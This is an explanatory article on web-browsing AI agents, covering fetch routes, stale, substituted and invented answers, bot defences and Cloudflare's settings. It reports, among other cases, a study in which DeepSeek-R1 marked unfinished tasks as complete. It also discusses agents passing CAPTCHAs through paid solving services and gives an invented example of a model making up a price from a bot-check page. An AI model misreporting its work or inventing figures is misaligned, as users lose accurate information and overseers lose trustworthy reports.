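# Web-browsing agents and anti-bot defences: failures when sites change, and answers built on stale or substituted pages

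## How a web agent obtains a page, and three ways its answer can be wrong

A web agent is a language-model system that fetches or operates web pages to answer a question or carry out a task. Examples include chat assistants that look things up online and programs that run unattended on a schedule, such as one that checks a supplier's stock every hour. The language model itself only reads and produces text, so it can't access the web directly. To get a page, it writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software, called a tool, fetches the page and returns its text.

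Users see only the agent's final answer, such as a price, a date or a rule, often with a link. That answer depends partly on decisions by the site's owner and the agent's vendor. The owner decides what to send to which visitors, and many sites run bot defences, which are measures that recognise, test, limit or refuse automated visitors. The vendor decides how to request pages, how much of each page to pass to the model and how long to keep a copy. When the requested page does not arrive, an agent can report the failure or answer from whatever text it has.

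In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) divide a search agent's work into three stages and compare each with an older kind of web software. When an agent fetches a page on demand for one user, it resembles a browser. When it rewrites the page into a form that a model can take in, it resembles a transcoding proxy, a server between visitor and site that alters pages on the way. When it answers later questions from a copy it has kept, it resembles a shared cache, a store of pages that serves many users. The web has conventions for each of these older roles, but an agent fits none of these roles exactly, so its vendor has to decide which conventions to follow.

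### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a user has asked an agent to report every morning what one shop charges for a particular coffee machine. On day 1 the price is 479 dollars.

The model receives the user's question with a description of the tools it may use, then either calls a tool or answers from what it learned in training. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, its model Claude fetches when a request points to a specific page or document, such as a request to summarise the article at a given address, but not when asked a general question about good practice in software design. Some answers are therefore, by design, not based on any fetched page.

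The agent then needs an address. If the user hasn't supplied one, the agent has to search for it. OpenAI's documentation lists searching the web, opening a page, and finding something within a page as three separate actions. For security reasons, Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the model cannot make one up. A mistake at this point carries through to the answer. If the search turns up last year's version of the coffee machine, the price will be for the wrong product even if every later step works.

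The tool then requests the page using HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange pages. The server replies with a three-digit status code, header fields with technical details, and a body, which is normally the page's source. The reply may instead redirect the tool to another address, and software commonly follows such redirects automatically, so the agent may receive a different page from the one at the address it requested.

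A page's source includes layout instructions, scripts and menus that a model does not need. The tool converts the source to plain text, extracts the text of PDFs, and may cut long documents short. Anthropic lets developers set a length limit beyond which the tool truncates the page. In a newer version of the tool, the model can write a small program that filters the page before any of it reaches the model. Chen and colleagues point out that no HTTP rule governs what an agent may drop at this stage or what it must tell the user about the loss. If the converter discards the part of the page that contains the shop's price, the model gets a product page without a price.

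The remaining text goes into the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time), along with the question and any earlier messages. The model can use the status code, the final address or the time of the fetch only if the tool passes them on.

Last, the model writes its answer, with or without citations. OpenAI's search tool includes links in the text by default. Anthropic makes citations optional for fetched pages. Google's *URL context*, the documentation for a comparable tool, describes annotations that link part of an answer to the address it came from. An address does not show which version of the page the model read.

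On day 1 all of this works, and the agent correctly reports 479 dollars.

### Static fetch, rendered fetch, stored copy

A tool can get hold of a page by three routes, and they fail in different ways.

A static fetch makes one request for a page's source and doesn't run its scripts. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used a client that works this way, follows redirects and gives up after 20 seconds. This method takes the fewest resources and works well when the text is in the source. Many sites, however, first send a frame with a menu and a footer, then load the product or article with JavaScript. A static fetch of such a page returns only the frame. Anthropic states that its fetch tool does not currently support websites rendered dynamically with JavaScript.

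A rendered fetch loads the page in a real browser engine so that its scripts run. Zhang's second client did this with Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, running without a visible window. It waited up to eight seconds for network traffic to go quiet, then saved the visible text and a screenshot. Anything that loads later is missing from the record. Rendering takes more time and computing power than a static fetch, and a site can still refuse an automated browser.

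The third route involves no contact with the site at all. The tool uses a stored copy, a version of the page kept from an earlier fetch, or it reads from a search index, a collection of pages that a search company gathered in advance. Vendors differ in how much they rely on this:

- Google describes a two-step procedure in which its tool looks in an internal index first and makes a live fetch only if the page is not there.
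- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, serves both searches and page fetches by default from a snapshot of web content inside its own network.
- OpenAI offers developers of agents a live mode, which is the default, and a cached mode that searches saved content without touching the live internet.

Stored copies are quick and cheap, and they still work when the site is down, but they may be out of date. Google Cloud warns in *URL context* that its index may not be current and that some information may be stale. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own cache.

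The user does not normally choose the route, and it can change without notice. Google's procedure is to fetch a brand-new product page live, but the same page may come from the index once Google has added it.

### What a status code declares

The first digit of a status code gives the class of the reply: 2 for success, 3 for redirection, 4 for a problem with the request, 5 for a problem at the server. The HTTP standard, maintained by the standards body IETF, defines four of the five codes that matter most here. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), a supplement to the standard, defines the fifth, 429.

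- 200 (OK): the request succeeded, and the body is meant to be the requested page.
- 403 (Forbidden): the server understood the request and refuses to fulfil it.
- 404 (Not Found): the server found no current version of the page, or will not disclose that one exists.
- 429 (Too Many Requests): the visitor has sent too many requests in a given time.
- 503 (Service Unavailable): the server cannot handle the request for now, because of overload or maintenance.

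Servers have a good deal of freedom in choosing which status code to send. The IETF allows a server to send 404 instead of 403 to hide a forbidden page. Nottingham and Fielding's specification does not require a server to use 429, and a server under heavy load may drop the connection instead. The protocol also does not check that the body sent with a 200 is the page the visitor requested. The body may instead be an empty frame, the site's homepage, or a challenge page that asks the visitor to prove that it is not a bot. A silent fetch failure is a response that has status 200 but lacks the requested page's main content.

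The problem is older than language models. Nottingham and Fielding discuss captive portals, the login pages that a hotel or airport network shows before it lets anyone online. A person using a browser recognises the login page, but other software cannot distinguish the portal's reply from one sent by the site it contacted. In their example, a browser that requests a site's icon through a portal often keeps the portal's icon in its cache long after the user has logged in. They introduced a new HTTP status code, 511, so that a network could mark a reply as not coming from the site.

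A site's status code can also get lost before it reaches the model. When Anthropic's fetch tool fails, the company's API still returns a 200, because the API call itself worked, and the error appears in the response body. A program that checks only the API's status code will count the failed fetch as a success. The error label in the body, `url_not_accessible`, means that an HTTP error prevented the fetch, so the label alone does not distinguish a missing page from a site that refused the visit. This is still a signalled failure, meaning that the tool's response marks it as an error, whereas an unsignalled failure reaches the model marked as a success.

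### The ninth morning

In the invented coffee machine example, the tool copies the product page on day 6 and reuses that copy on days 7 and 8. This does no harm because the price has not changed. The night after day 8, the shop raises the price to 499 dollars and adds a challenge page for automated visitors. On day 9 the tool tries to fetch the product page again and receives the challenge page instead.

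Suppose that when a fetch fails, the tool returns its last good copy of the page without any notice that it has done so. The model reads the copy from day 6, and the agent reports that the machine costs 479 dollars today. This is a stale answer, because the agent presents what an old copy showed as the current state of the page. The statement would have been true if the agent had given the price as of day 6 instead of today.

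Suppose instead that the shop redirects the tool to its homepage, where a smaller machine is on offer for 459 dollars. If the agent reports 459, it has given a substituted answer, which comes from a different page than the one requested. The homepage is genuine and up to date, so a fresh fetch would not help. Substitution can also happen one step earlier, if an agent that cannot get into the shop searches again, finds a reseller who charges 469, and reports that figure as the shop's price. Using the reseller's page is acceptable if the agent names it.

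In a third version, the tool passes the challenge page to the model as though it were the product page. The page has a prompt to confirm that the visitor is human, but no price. The model still writes 489 dollars, a plausible figure for such a machine. This is an invented value, because it appears on no page that the agent retrieved, old or new. Fabrication is the wider term for any specific claim stated as fact that is wrong or that the retrieved material does not support.

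If the agent can't get the page, an honest answer would be roughly that the shop's site returned a bot check instead of the product page, so there is no price for this morning. Users would rather have a price, but this answer is more useful than a wrong price because they know to look for themselves.

Some cases fall between these kinds. For example, the model may have its own eight earlier reports of 479 dollars in its context, receive the challenge page, and write 479 again. Nothing retrieved that morning supports the figure, so it looks invented, but the page did show that price a few days earlier. Classifying the error requires knowing what the tool returned on day 9 and what else was in the model's context.

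These distinctions matter because a check that catches one kind of error can miss another. A program that searches the retrieved text for the reported number would catch the invented 489 but miss the stale 479 and the substituted 459, since both appear in the text the model read.

### Why the answer's text does not show its origin

The sentence "The coffee machine costs 479 dollars today" could come from a live fetch on a morning when the price has not changed, from the copy made on day 6, from the page of a neighbouring product that happens to cost 479, or from a guess. The wording can be the same in every case, and Chen and colleagues observe that nothing in an answer shows whether it came from a live fetch or a stored copy. A correct figure does not prove that the process was sound either. The reports on days 7 and 8 were right only because the shop had not changed its price.

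A link to the page is only a partial remedy. A user who clicks it opens the live page in an ordinary browser, probably gets past the challenge, and finds 499 dollars. This reveals the error but not its cause, and someone who asked for a daily report wanted to avoid opening the page every day. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a similar real case. A user asked about certain limits in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Claude linked to the correct page of Slack's official documentation but insisted that it gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. The page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Switching models and asking Claude to investigate again changed nothing, which would make sense if each attempt read the same stored copy. The user thought the cache was the most likely cause, but this was an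 inference.

Some of the missing information reaches the developer who builds the product, but the user sees it only if the developer chooses to display it. Anthropic's tool attaches to each result the address it fetched and a timestamp, `retrieved_at`. Google's tool returns a status for each attempt to retrieve a page, which Google describes as "mainly useful for debugging". The model may also be left to decide what to do when a retrieval fails. AWS explains that if a page is not in its cache, the model may either notify the user or "build a response based on the best information it has". A response built that way could give any of the three wrong prices, or the right one by chance.

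## How websites recognise and refuse automated visitors

In the coffee machine example, the shop turned the agent away with a challenge page. A challenge is often the last of several checks. Defence software has usually already looked at the name the visitor gives, the network address it comes from and the technical details of its browser. Many site owners get these checks from a content delivery network, a company whose servers sit between a site and its visitors. One of the largest is Cloudflare, which serves more than 20% of web domains, according to *Your site, your rules*, a post by Lee and Becker on the company's blog.

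### robots.txt and declared names

robots.txt is a plain text file in which a site's owner lists the parts of the site that automated visitors should stay out of. The owner can address all bots or name particular ones. The file doesn't block anything, because each bot's operator decides whether to follow it. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, summarise earlier research on this: many crawlers that collect pages for language models comply, whereas web agents often do not.

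In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) introduced a way for website owners to add preferences about AI to robots.txt, though crawlers can ignore them. For example, the line `search=yes,ai-train=no` means that the owner accepts search engines but objects to the training of models.

To refuse a bot outright, a site's owner needs a rule on the server. Each request normally includes a user agent header, which names the visiting software. ChatGPT, for instance, uses the name `ChatGPT-User` when it fetches a page for someone. The rule can return a 403 (Forbidden) error to chosen names. This works only on bots that give their real name, so it mainly affects honest operators. An owner who blocks every name used by an AI company to keep out training crawlers also turns away the assistant that a customer has sent to read one page.

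Cloudflare keeps a register of "Verified" bots, whose operators have shown that they represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. It blocks unverified bots by default. Until July 2026 it let verified bots in by default, but now, according to Lee and Becker, a verified bot gets in only if the website owner's settings allow its category.

### Network addresses and request rates

Every request comes from an IP address, which shows whose network the visitor is using. Defence software can compare the address with records of past abuse. It may also treat a hosting company's addresses as riskier than a household's, since few people browse from a data centre. Depending on the result, it lets the request through, refuses it or checks it more closely. A rate limit is a simpler defence, in which the software counts one visitor's requests and refuses any beyond a maximum, often with an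 HTTP 429 error.

Both methods are weak because an address doesn't identify a single person. A VPN, a service that routes its customers' traffic through its servers, puts many people behind a few addresses. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* cites Google as saying that shared VPN networks can trigger its bot checks when their traffic resembles automation. An agent that runs on a rented server has a similar problem because it may share a network with someone else's scraper. A rate limit can also stop an agent that compares forty coffee machines in two minutes, although a human shopper might open as many pages in an afternoon.

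Fayolle and colleagues consider address reputation insufficient by itself, because bots change addresses easily. Sites therefore combine it with other signals.

### Browser fingerprints and behaviour

A fingerprint is a set of technical details that together indicate what kind of software a visitor is using. The server can collect some of these details before it sends a page. To set up an encrypted connection, the visitor's software sends an opening message listing the encryption methods it supports, and the content and order of that list vary between programs. If the user agent identifies the software as Chrome but the opening message does not look like Chrome's, the defence software can treat this as a warning sign.

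Once a page loads, a script on it can read the browser's version, screen size, fonts and plugins. A static fetch doesn't run the script, so it sends none of this data, and a site that requires the data can refuse the visitor.

Some scripts check specifically for automation. Browsers controlled by Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, indicate this in a property called `navigator.webdriver`. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, recorded which properties scripts read on the homepages of 7,944 popular sites. On 34% of the sites a script read `navigator.webdriver`, and on 46% a script checked for at least one property useful only for detecting automation. A site that checks for automation does not always refuse automated visitors, since the owner may only want statistics.

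Fingerprinting can mistake a person for a bot when their browser is unusual. Missing plugins and odd fonts count as signs of automation, but a browser set up for privacy may show them too.

Behavioural checks use a visitor's actions to estimate whether the visitor is human. Google's reCAPTCHA, a widely used bot check, analyses cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour, according to Fayolle and colleagues. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader may not produce the usual cursor movements, and a first-time visitor has no cookies from earlier visits. An agent that opens one page and leaves provides little behaviour to judge, which may itself look suspicious.

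### Challenges

If these signals are inconclusive, the site can use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people and programs apart. Early CAPTCHAs had visitors read distorted text, and later ones used pictures, puzzles, audio or a checkbox.

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these interactive defences from non-interactive ones, such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which run in the background and may never show the visitor anything. Site owners have moved towards non-interactive defences largely because visible puzzles drive customers away. However, a visitor who is wrongly suspected may get no puzzle to solve, and so no chance to correct the mistake.

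Proof of work is a different kind of challenge. Anubis, an open-source program, makes the visitor's browser complete a calculation before it gets the page. This takes little computation for one visit, but a lot for a crawler that requests millions of pages. The calculation does not test whether the visitor is human. It stops any visitor that can't perform it, such as a static fetch or a person who has switched off JavaScript, and people with old phones have to wait longer.

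Cloudflare also offers AI Labyrinth, which sends suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their time and computing power. The agent receives ordinary-looking text instead of a refusal, so it may not detect that anything went wrong.

### How one setting can shut out a working agent

Bot defences often combine many signals into a single score. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0, and the site's owner chooses the threshold a visitor must reach, which is 0.5 by default. A site may refuse visitors who score lower or ask them for further proof, such as an extra login step.

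Suppose the coffee shop uses such a score and the agent gets 0.6 every morning. The agent passes while the threshold is 0.5. After a run of fraudulent orders, the shop raises the threshold to 0.7 and refuses the agent the next morning. Neither the agent nor the product page has changed, so the agent's developer will find no fault in the code. The shop also refuses a customer whose VPN lowers her score to 0.6.

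If some customers score lower than some fraudsters, any threshold involves a trade-off between missing fraud and refusing customers. In an invented example, the shop gets 10,000 visits a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. The old threshold stops 120 of the fraudulent visits and wrongly refuses 1% of the genuine ones, which is 98. The new threshold stops 180 and wrongly refuses 3%, which is 294. The change stops 60 more fraudulent visits a day but also refuses 196 more genuine ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a fraudulent order costs compared with a lost sale.

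### How often sites refuse automated browsers

In late February and early March 2026, Gundelach and colleagues measured refusals by visiting the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites on the Tranco list, a ranking that researchers often use. They visited each site with Chromium and Firefox, running each browser both with a visible window and without one ("headless"), and made no attempt to hide the automation. They define a soft block as a response with status 403, 429 or 503.

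| Browser | Sites that returned a success code | Soft blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 55.5% | 15.2% |
| Chromium, visible window | 64.4% | 7.2% |
| Firefox, headless | 64.6% | 6.8% |
| Firefox, visible window | 64.6% | 6.8% |

The percentages are shares of all 10,000 sites, including more than 2,000 that could not be reached for technical reasons such as a failed connection. Counting only the sites that returned a success code or a soft block, about 22% refused headless Chromium and about 10% refused each of the other three configurations. Zhang also used a headless Chromium browser for rendered fetches.

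A 403 can have causes other than a bot defence, so the researchers examined the 1,554 sites that had refused at least one browser. On 59% of them, the response contained known marks of a bot-defence vendor. Another 23% refused some of the four browsers but not others, which also suggests bot detection. The remaining 18% refused every browser that got a response, possibly because of the country or network the visits came from. In a follow-up experiment on sites that had refused only headless Chromium, the request headers alone explained 75% of those refusals.

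Whether a site refused a browser depended more on its hosting provider than on its popularity. Of the sites hosted with Cloudflare, 37% refused at least one browser, compared with 26% of those with Akamai, another large content delivery network, and 5% of those with Google.

These figures don't measure how often sites refuse AI agents, because the visits used no language model, came from a single German data centre and went only to homepages. The researchers also didn't compare them with visits by people browsing normally. The true refusal rate for these browsers is probably higher, because the researchers could not count refusals that arrive with status 200. An earlier crawl by Vastel and colleagues, published in 2020, found that 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked headless Chromium, but it used a different site list and method, so the two numbers don't give a reliable growth rate.

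### Whether the defences stop AI agents

Fayolle and colleagues tested agents on websites they had built to observe visitors. Between January and May 2026, they sent 12 tools, including six web agents based on language models, to sites with nine defence setups. These included robots.txt, user-agent rules, two CAPTCHA products, Anubis, Cloudflare's free tools and two combinations. To succeed, an agent had to fill in and submit a form with an identifier newly generated by the page, so an agent working from a stored copy would fail.

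Some agents got through every defence, even though the available signals could have identified them. The researchers could tell all six agents apart from people, and from one another, by combining network, header and browser fingerprints. Features meant to make an agent look less like a bot often made it easier to detect. The researchers ran tools both on local machines and in the cloud, and where a tool ran may have affected its results. They work at French universities and research institutes, so the local visits may have come from university network addresses, which probably look less suspicious than a rented server's.

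Ousat and colleagues tested eight browser agents on seven web forms of their own, each with a different configuration of hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA or Turnstile. They also tested seven paid CAPTCHA-solving services, which solved the interactive challenges every time but passed reCAPTCHA v3 in only 23% of attempts on average. The agents' main obstacle was the non-interactive checks, which assess how trustworthy the browser and account appear and rejected some agents without setting a puzzle. reCAPTCHA and Turnstile weighted different signals, so an agent that passes one may fail the other.

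Both experiments used test sites, so neither shows how often ordinary shop or news sites refuse agents. But they do suggest that a visible puzzle is a poor filter, because it stops a customer's agent that can't or won't solve it while letting through someone who pays a solving service.

Score-based checks are already common. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of the four main CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of 350,174 landing pages, about 10%. Two-thirds of those 35,786 pages used the score-based reCAPTCHA v3. The real share of sites is higher, since many place such checks only on login or checkout pages.

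### Cloudflare's default settings

Most agents will encounter a bot defence that the site's owner has not customised, so the provider's default settings matter. Cloudflare has changed its defaults several times.

Cloudflare introduced a one-click option to block AI crawlers in July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default if they had neither permission nor a payment arrangement. The dispute was then mainly about training data, and Lee and Becker say the "Block AI bots" preset covered bots that crawled for training.

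On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three categories that owners can control separately:

- Search covers crawlers that index a site in order to answer questions about it later.
- Training covers crawlers that collect content to train or fine-tune a model.
- Agent covers automated visits on a person's behalf, usually in real time. It includes both a chat assistant that fetches a page and a model that operates a browser.

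For each category, the owner can block bots on all pages, block them only on pages with ads, or allow them. Cloudflare automatically detects which pages display ads, according to its documentation, *Block AI Bots*. An agent could therefore read one page of a site and be refused on the next. It is less clear how Cloudflare would classify the daily coffee machine check. The agent acts for a customer, but Cloudflare has a separate "Data Collection" category that includes price scraping.

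Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) announced that from 15 September, new domains would by default block Training and Agent bots on pages with ads and allow Search. Cloudflare launched a somewhat different version that day. According to its press release, new websites see "proposed recommended settings" that depend on how they make money. For sites with advertising, these settings block agents on pages that carry ads, and for all other sites they allow search, training and agents. Owners can change any of the settings.

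The change also affects some older sites. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reports that sites that had used either blocking option of the old "Block AI Bots" switch now block agents on pages with ads. An owner who turned on that switch to keep content out of training may therefore be blocking readers' assistants without having chosen to. Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* says the new defaults also apply to existing free customers who have not changed their settings. That claim remains uncertain because Cloudflare's July announcement and September press release describe the defaults only for new domains and new websites.

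Site owners can object to AI training in robots.txt, and Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, describes a feature that rewrites the file to match their settings. Owners have no equivalent opt-out directive for agents yet and can only block them, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*.

The recommended settings still allow search crawlers, so an agent that can't open a live page may find an indexed copy instead.

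### The reasons for refusing agents, and the cost

Owners have good reasons to limit automated traffic, but these reasons don't apply equally to every visit by an agent.

One reason websites refuse automated visitors is the load they create. Fayolle and colleagues describe training crawlers that return to the same pages several times a day and can cause outages. A single page request from a customer's agent adds little by comparison. Thousands of agents checking a price every hour could still become expensive to serve, but a rate limit would address that without blocking them all.

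Fraud and account security give websites a stronger reason to refuse agents that log in or pay. Criminals use bots to try stolen passwords on many sites, and Ousat and colleagues cite Akamai's count of 193 billion such attempts in 2024. According to Engadget, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief said that some agents transfer money using login details that customers have shared, a method he called "not secure". The bank blocks such methods where it can. These concerns justify strict checks on logins and payments, but they are a weaker reason for hiding a public price from agents.

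Pages with ads are different, because even one polite visit by an agent brings the publisher no human attention to sell. Lee and Becker argue that an ad is a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* describes news publishers' worry about also losing visitors, because people who get an answer from an AI system have less reason to open the article. A default that blocks agents only where there are ads fits this concern fairly well. It is less suitable for a shop that shows a few ads but earns most of its money from sales, because the agent may be helping someone to buy.

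Some companies also want to control who sells through their site. eBay's user agreement, for example, prohibits buying agents that it has not authorised.

When a site refuses a customer's agent, the customer has to do the task by hand, and the shop may lose a sale. Some refusals are accidental. Engadget reports that Walmart did not intend its human-verification checks to stop a shopping assistant, and that Zillow's anti-scraping defences sometimes catch agents that the company permits. Owners may find it hard to tell how many blocked requests came from people who wanted to buy something, because a customer's agent can look much like a scraper in the site's records.

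## What happens to an agent when a site changes

A web agent that worked yesterday can fail today because the site has changed in one of three ways. The page may have a new layout that moves the same information to a different place. The site may have a new access rule, so the server no longer sends the page to the agent. Or it may have added a step before the page, such as a login or a cookie consent banner. Users tend to describe all three as "it stopped working", but the remedies differ. A better model may cope with a new layout, but it won't help if the server doesn't send the page.

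The effect of a site change also depends on how the software reads pages. A scripted scraper has no language model and looks for information in a fixed place. Some agents read the page's source or a simplified version of it. Others use screenshots to decide where to click, and some use both text and screenshots.

### A new layout

Suppose the coffee machine's shop redesigns its product page and still charges 499 dollars. A scraper copies whatever is in the page element named `price`. If the redesign removes that name, the scraper finds nothing and either stops with an error or leaves a blank, depending on its code. Both failures are easy to notice. A worse failure occurs if the new page uses the name `price` for the monthly instalment, because the scraper then reports 42 dollars without an error.

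An agent that reads page text doesn't depend on the element's name, so it can find "499 dollars" anywhere in the text. But it will miss the price if it uses a static fetch and the new page loads the price with JavaScript, or if the new page is longer and the tool cuts it off before the price. The new page may also show a members' price of 449 dollars beside the ordinary one, and the model may pick the wrong figure. That error is hard to spot because the number is on the right page.

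An agent that works from screenshots relies mostly on where things are and how they look. After a redesign, the price may be further down the page or behind a tab, and a small icon may have replaced the search box. The agent may scroll and click for a long time without finding what it needs, so an unusually long run is a warning sign. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, found that Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, tended to take longer on tasks it failed than on tasks it completed.

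### The same sites in six designs

The effect of a redesign is difficult to measure on the live web because a site's content and defences may change at the same time. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, avoided this problem by building their own encyclopedia, news site and shop, each with six designs. They worked from old snapshots in the Internet Archive to imitate different eras of the web.

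Versions 1 and 2 resemble the early web, with features such as a search box at the bottom of the page and long articles without a table of contents. Versions 3 and 4 are tidier. Version 5 resembles today's web, with icons in place of words and pop-up ads. Version 6 of the encyclopedia and the news site has a clean, minimal design, while version 6 of the shop reuses the interface of an earlier research benchmark. The content and tasks are the same in every version, so any difference in success comes from the design.

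The benchmark has 231 goals, or 1,386 tasks across the six versions. Ishmam and Marino set aside 768 tasks for training, which leaves 103 goals per version for testing. A program marked each run as a success or a failure. People completed 97.1% of the tasks.

The tested agents used small open-source models with at most 12 billion parameters. One, Qwen-3 VL 8B, can read both text and pictures, so the researchers could run the same model with different views of the page. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed. The accessibility tree is the outline of a page that browsers prepare for screen readers, and a labelled screenshot has a number drawn on each button and link.

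| What the model received | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML source | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Labelled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Plain screenshot | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With labelled screenshots, the model's success rate was about eight times as high on the version it handled best as on the one it handled worst. With either kind of text, the gap between its highest and lowest success rates was about 8 percentage points. With plain screenshots, its success rate varied little only because it nearly always failed.

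Ishmam and Marino conclude that text is the more robust input, probably because a site's appearance changes more than its code. Their results for a second model, Gemma-3 12B, give this less support, because its success varied almost as much with HTML (7.2 points) as with labelled screenshots (7.4 points).

The hardest design also depended on the type of input. Qwen-3 VL 8B did worst on version 1 when it used labelled screenshots and on version 5 when it read text. Early web pages are awkward to look at but have simpler code than modern ones, so a redesign that makes a site easier for people may make it harder for an agent that reads the source.

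Training an agent on a single design can make it worse at using other designs. The researchers trained a text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on version 1 alone. It then completed 23.0% of tasks on version 1 but only 9.7% on version 5, down from 18.8% before training. When they trained it on versions 1 to 5 instead, it completed 29.7% on version 6, which it had never seen, up from 23.0% before training. A company that tunes an agent on a supplier's current website may therefore make it less able to handle a redesign. Training on many designs seems safer but needs more data.

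These numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary redesign, since few sites move from one era of the web to another all at once. The models were also weak (the best untrained one completed 29.2% of tasks), and larger commercial models might cope much better. The pass-or-fail marking gave an agent that admitted it could not find the answer the same mark as one that gave a wrong answer, a difference that matters for a daily price check.

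### A new access rule

Now suppose the shop leaves the product page alone but starts blocking automated visitors. The scraper receives a 403 error, or a challenge page with no element named `price`. An agent that reads text receives the text of the refusal, and an agent that uses screenshots receives an image of it. All three could still read the product page if the shop sent it to them.

A scraper that fetches a page without running its scripts fails any anti-bot check that relies on a script, while an agent that controls a real browser may pass.

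When a site blocks a scraper with a 403 error, the cause is fairly clear. If the site instead returns a challenge page with status 200, the scraper finds no `price`, just as it might after a redesign, and its developer may spend a day repairing an extraction rule that was never broken. A quick first test is to open the page in an ordinary browser. If the page looks the same as before, the layout is probably not the cause.

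CAPTCHAs were a recurring cause of failure for agents on the live web in *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Each participant described a task, watched two agents attempt it, chose the better one and commented on individual steps. The study kept 109 tasks from 98 people and compared five models, all of which controlled the browser through the same open-source software, Browser Use.

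The travel site Expedia reliably showed these agents a CAPTCHA, so the researchers wrote 220 more tasks for that site. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to a different website much more often than the other models. Switching may suit a traveller who wants any cheap hotel in Houston, but if the traveller asked for the cheapest hotel on Expedia, a price from another site is a substituted answer unless the agent names its source. Anupam and colleagues caution that such failures may be specific to their system, and an agent with a different setup might encounter CAPTCHAs on other sites.

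### A new step before the page

A consent banner usually lies on top of a page that has already loaded. A scraper that reads the page source may not be affected, because the price is still there, but one that has to click a button can fail if the banner covers it. An agent that reads text may receive the banner's wording mixed in with the product details. An agent that uses only screenshots can't read what the banner covers, so it has to close the banner first.

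Anupam and colleagues tested agents built on five models with 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which showed the agents a privacy banner. Four of the models received a screenshot and a list of the page's elements, but DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, received only the list. R1 never noticed the banner, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. The researchers concluded that R1 misled users and could not recognise that its task was unfinished.

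R1 could have answered correctly without closing the banner if the list of page elements included the headlines under it. The test recorded whether an agent marked a task as complete, not whether its answer was right. R1 also came first in the participants' votes on the original 109 tasks, which would be odd if it regularly failed to do them. o4-mini, one of the five models being compared, judged what had happened in each run. The experiment shows that a text-only agent can miss a step that is obvious in a screenshot, but the number of wrong answers this caused is unknown.

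A login is harder to get past, because the server normally withholds the content until the visitor signs in. A scraper finds no price on the login page. Either kind of agent can recognise the login form, but without an account it has to stop and ask the user.

Some new steps change a page's content without hiding it. If the shop starts asking visitors for their delivery region, it may show a default region's price until they choose. A scraper or an agent could copy that price with no sign of a problem, even though this customer would pay a different amount.

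A site can also appear to change when only the agent's location has changed. Akkil and colleagues note that websites may have to show cookie banners in the European Union, and that the sports site ESPN can have an entirely different layout depending on the visitor's location. Moving an agent to a data centre in another country may therefore cause new failures.

### How benchmarks count blocked tasks

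TimeWarp runs on the researchers' own copies of websites, so its agents don't encounter real bot defences. Agents do encounter them in benchmarks on the live web, where scores depend partly on how the benchmark counts a blocked task.

WebVoyager, a widely used benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Its creators tried to leave out sites with CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues report that Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now show them intermittently or refuse access. Of the 11 WebVoyager evaluations they compared, three (one of the agent Wilbur and two of Agent-E) counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and the rule for the other eight was unknown.

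An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Websites block agent A on 15 tasks, and it completes 68 of the other 85. They block agent B on 5, and it completes 72 of the other 95. Under a third possible rule, a person clears each block and the agent then continues. Suppose agent A completes 12 of its 15 blocked tasks with this help, and agent B completes 4 of its 5.

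| How blocked tasks count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 68 of 100 (68%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Not at all | 68 of 85 (80%) | 72 of 95 (76%) |
| After a person clears the block | 80 of 100 (80%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Agent B wins if blocks count as failures, and agent A wins under the other two rules. The first row is more useful to a customer who wants to know how many jobs will get done without help. A developer choosing a model may care more about the second, because it shows how well each agent uses the pages it reaches. If the two agents ran on different days or from different networks, the number of blocks may reflect those conditions more than the agents. Publishing the number of blocked tasks along with the score would be most useful.

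Leaving blocked tasks out of the score also hides the difference between an agent that reports the block and one that invents a price.

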